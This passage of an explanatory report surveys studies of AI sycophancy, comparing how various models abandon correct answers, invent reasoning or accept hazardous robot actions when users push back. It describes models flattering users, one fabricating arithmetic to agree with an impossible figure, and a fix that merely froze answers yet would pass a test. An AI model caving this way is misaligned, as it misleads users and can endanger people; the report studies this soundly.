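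Human approval isn't the only possible cause. Some of the post-trained versions gave way too, even though they had been trained only on example replies and not yet on preferences. Examples of polite assistants accepting corrections might be enough to teach the habit. The models were also small, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and companies don't release the intermediate versions of their flagship models that a similar test would need.

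More direct evidence about a commercial model comes from OpenAI, which in 2025 withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable and restored an earlier version, as Kim and Khashabi mention. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. If that is right, training on user approval did reward agreement, but the company didn't want the result. "By design" would then be a fair description of the training method but not of the company's intent, at least in this case.

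*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared many models, including those behind the main chat products of September 2026, on questions from people facing a decision. Every model gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it, but newer models were not noticeably more sycophantic than older ones.

Instructions can reduce sycophancy. *FIGS* tested recent models with and without a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that emphasised facts. With the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's replies failed the sycophancy test in only 3.1% of conversations, and almost all the remaining failures across the models were mild. In Lee's test of the much smaller Qwen3-4B, an instruction not to change an answer without a reason barely lowered the rate at which the model abandoned right answers, from 7.9% to 7.3%.

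Lee also tried to suppress the behaviour by altering the model's internal activity as it replied. With one adjustment, the share of right answers that Qwen3-4B abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not change. The adjustment had made the model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong, yet it would have scored as a complete success on a test like the one by UNESCO and UCL.

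### Which models resist best

EcoEval, the climate benchmark by Lechtenbörger and colleagues, includes the test most similar to UNESCO and UCL's. The researchers asked eight models for climate figures. The user then either replied, "I don't think that is true," or claimed to have read that the answer was twice the correct figure. The models gave in to the user in 8.3% of conversations where the user simply expressed doubt and 22.8% of those where the user gave the doubled figure.

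The 8.3% is far below the roughly 29% that the UNESCO and UCL figures suggest for a first objection. Differences in the models, questions or scoring could explain the gap. The gap is at least a reason not to assume that the 29% figure applies whenever a user doubts a model's answer.

Some of the concessions in EcoEval were absurd. Llama 4 Scout correctly answered that the oceans had absorbed about 93% of the planet's extra heat. When the user claimed to have read 180%, the model invented arithmetic and agreed, although no share can exceed 100%. Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4 gave way easily, while Grok 4 and Qwen 3 resisted best. Each condition had about 22 replies per model, 180 in total, so small differences in rank mean little.

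Tang and colleagues found large differences when the pressure lasted longer. On questions with a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed in 25% of conversations after five turns and 65% after 25. Over the same span, the rate rose from 42% to 74% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 50% to 92% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 51% to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include a few conversations in which the model never gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which might have affected its score.

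The table sets out which models did well and badly in each test.

| Test | Form of pressure | Resisted well | Gave way often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | User describes invented film scenes as favourites | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Lechtenbörger and colleagues | User disputes a climate figure | Grok 4, Qwen 3 | Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Global Witness | User expresses distrust of scientists | Meta AI | Grok |
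| Tang and colleagues | User argues for a false assumption for up to 25 turns | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| *FIGS* | User applies pressure over several turns | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| *SayDo* | User insists on a hazardous robot action | GPT models | Claude Fable 5.2 |

Different models did best on different tests. Claude did best on films but often gave way in the robot test, where Claude Fable 5.2 yielded to pushback in 54 of the 220 episodes in which it controlled a robot step by step. The GPT models never yielded in 1,131 episodes with pushback, but in *FIGS*, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rule about resisting pressure more often than any other model. Grok resisted direct contradiction well but adapted the most to a conspiratorial user.

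Differences between versions explain only some of this. Claude Sonnet 4 confirmed the fewest Hitler references of the 12 models that Dutta and colleagues tried, but it was among the weakest in EcoEval's conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash confirmed most of the invented film scenes but was among the most resistant models in another part of EcoEval, where the user stated a wrong climate figure in the first message. A model's rank may depend on its knowledge of the subject and on the form of the pressure.

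Huang and Zhang have the best evidence that wording alone can change which models shift their answers most. They asked ten models to judge short moral stories, then either stated the opposite opinion or tentatively questioned the answer without offering another. The models' rankings under the two kinds of message were almost uncorrelated. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 percentage points after a contrary opinion and 4.7 after a tentative question, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. Only Claude Opus 5 was stable under both.

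A newer version isn't reliably better either. GPT-4o confirmed a Hitler reference in 55.2% of films, and its successor GPT-5 did so in 67.9%. But in *FIGS*, GPT-5.6 Sol had 50 failures of the most serious grade and GPT-6 Astra had only 12. Illingworth's small climate test, in which only ChatGPT gave way, produced a different ranking again. Someone choosing a chatbot for climate questions would therefore learn little from a ranking based on films or robots, and not much more from a climate ranking of last year's models.
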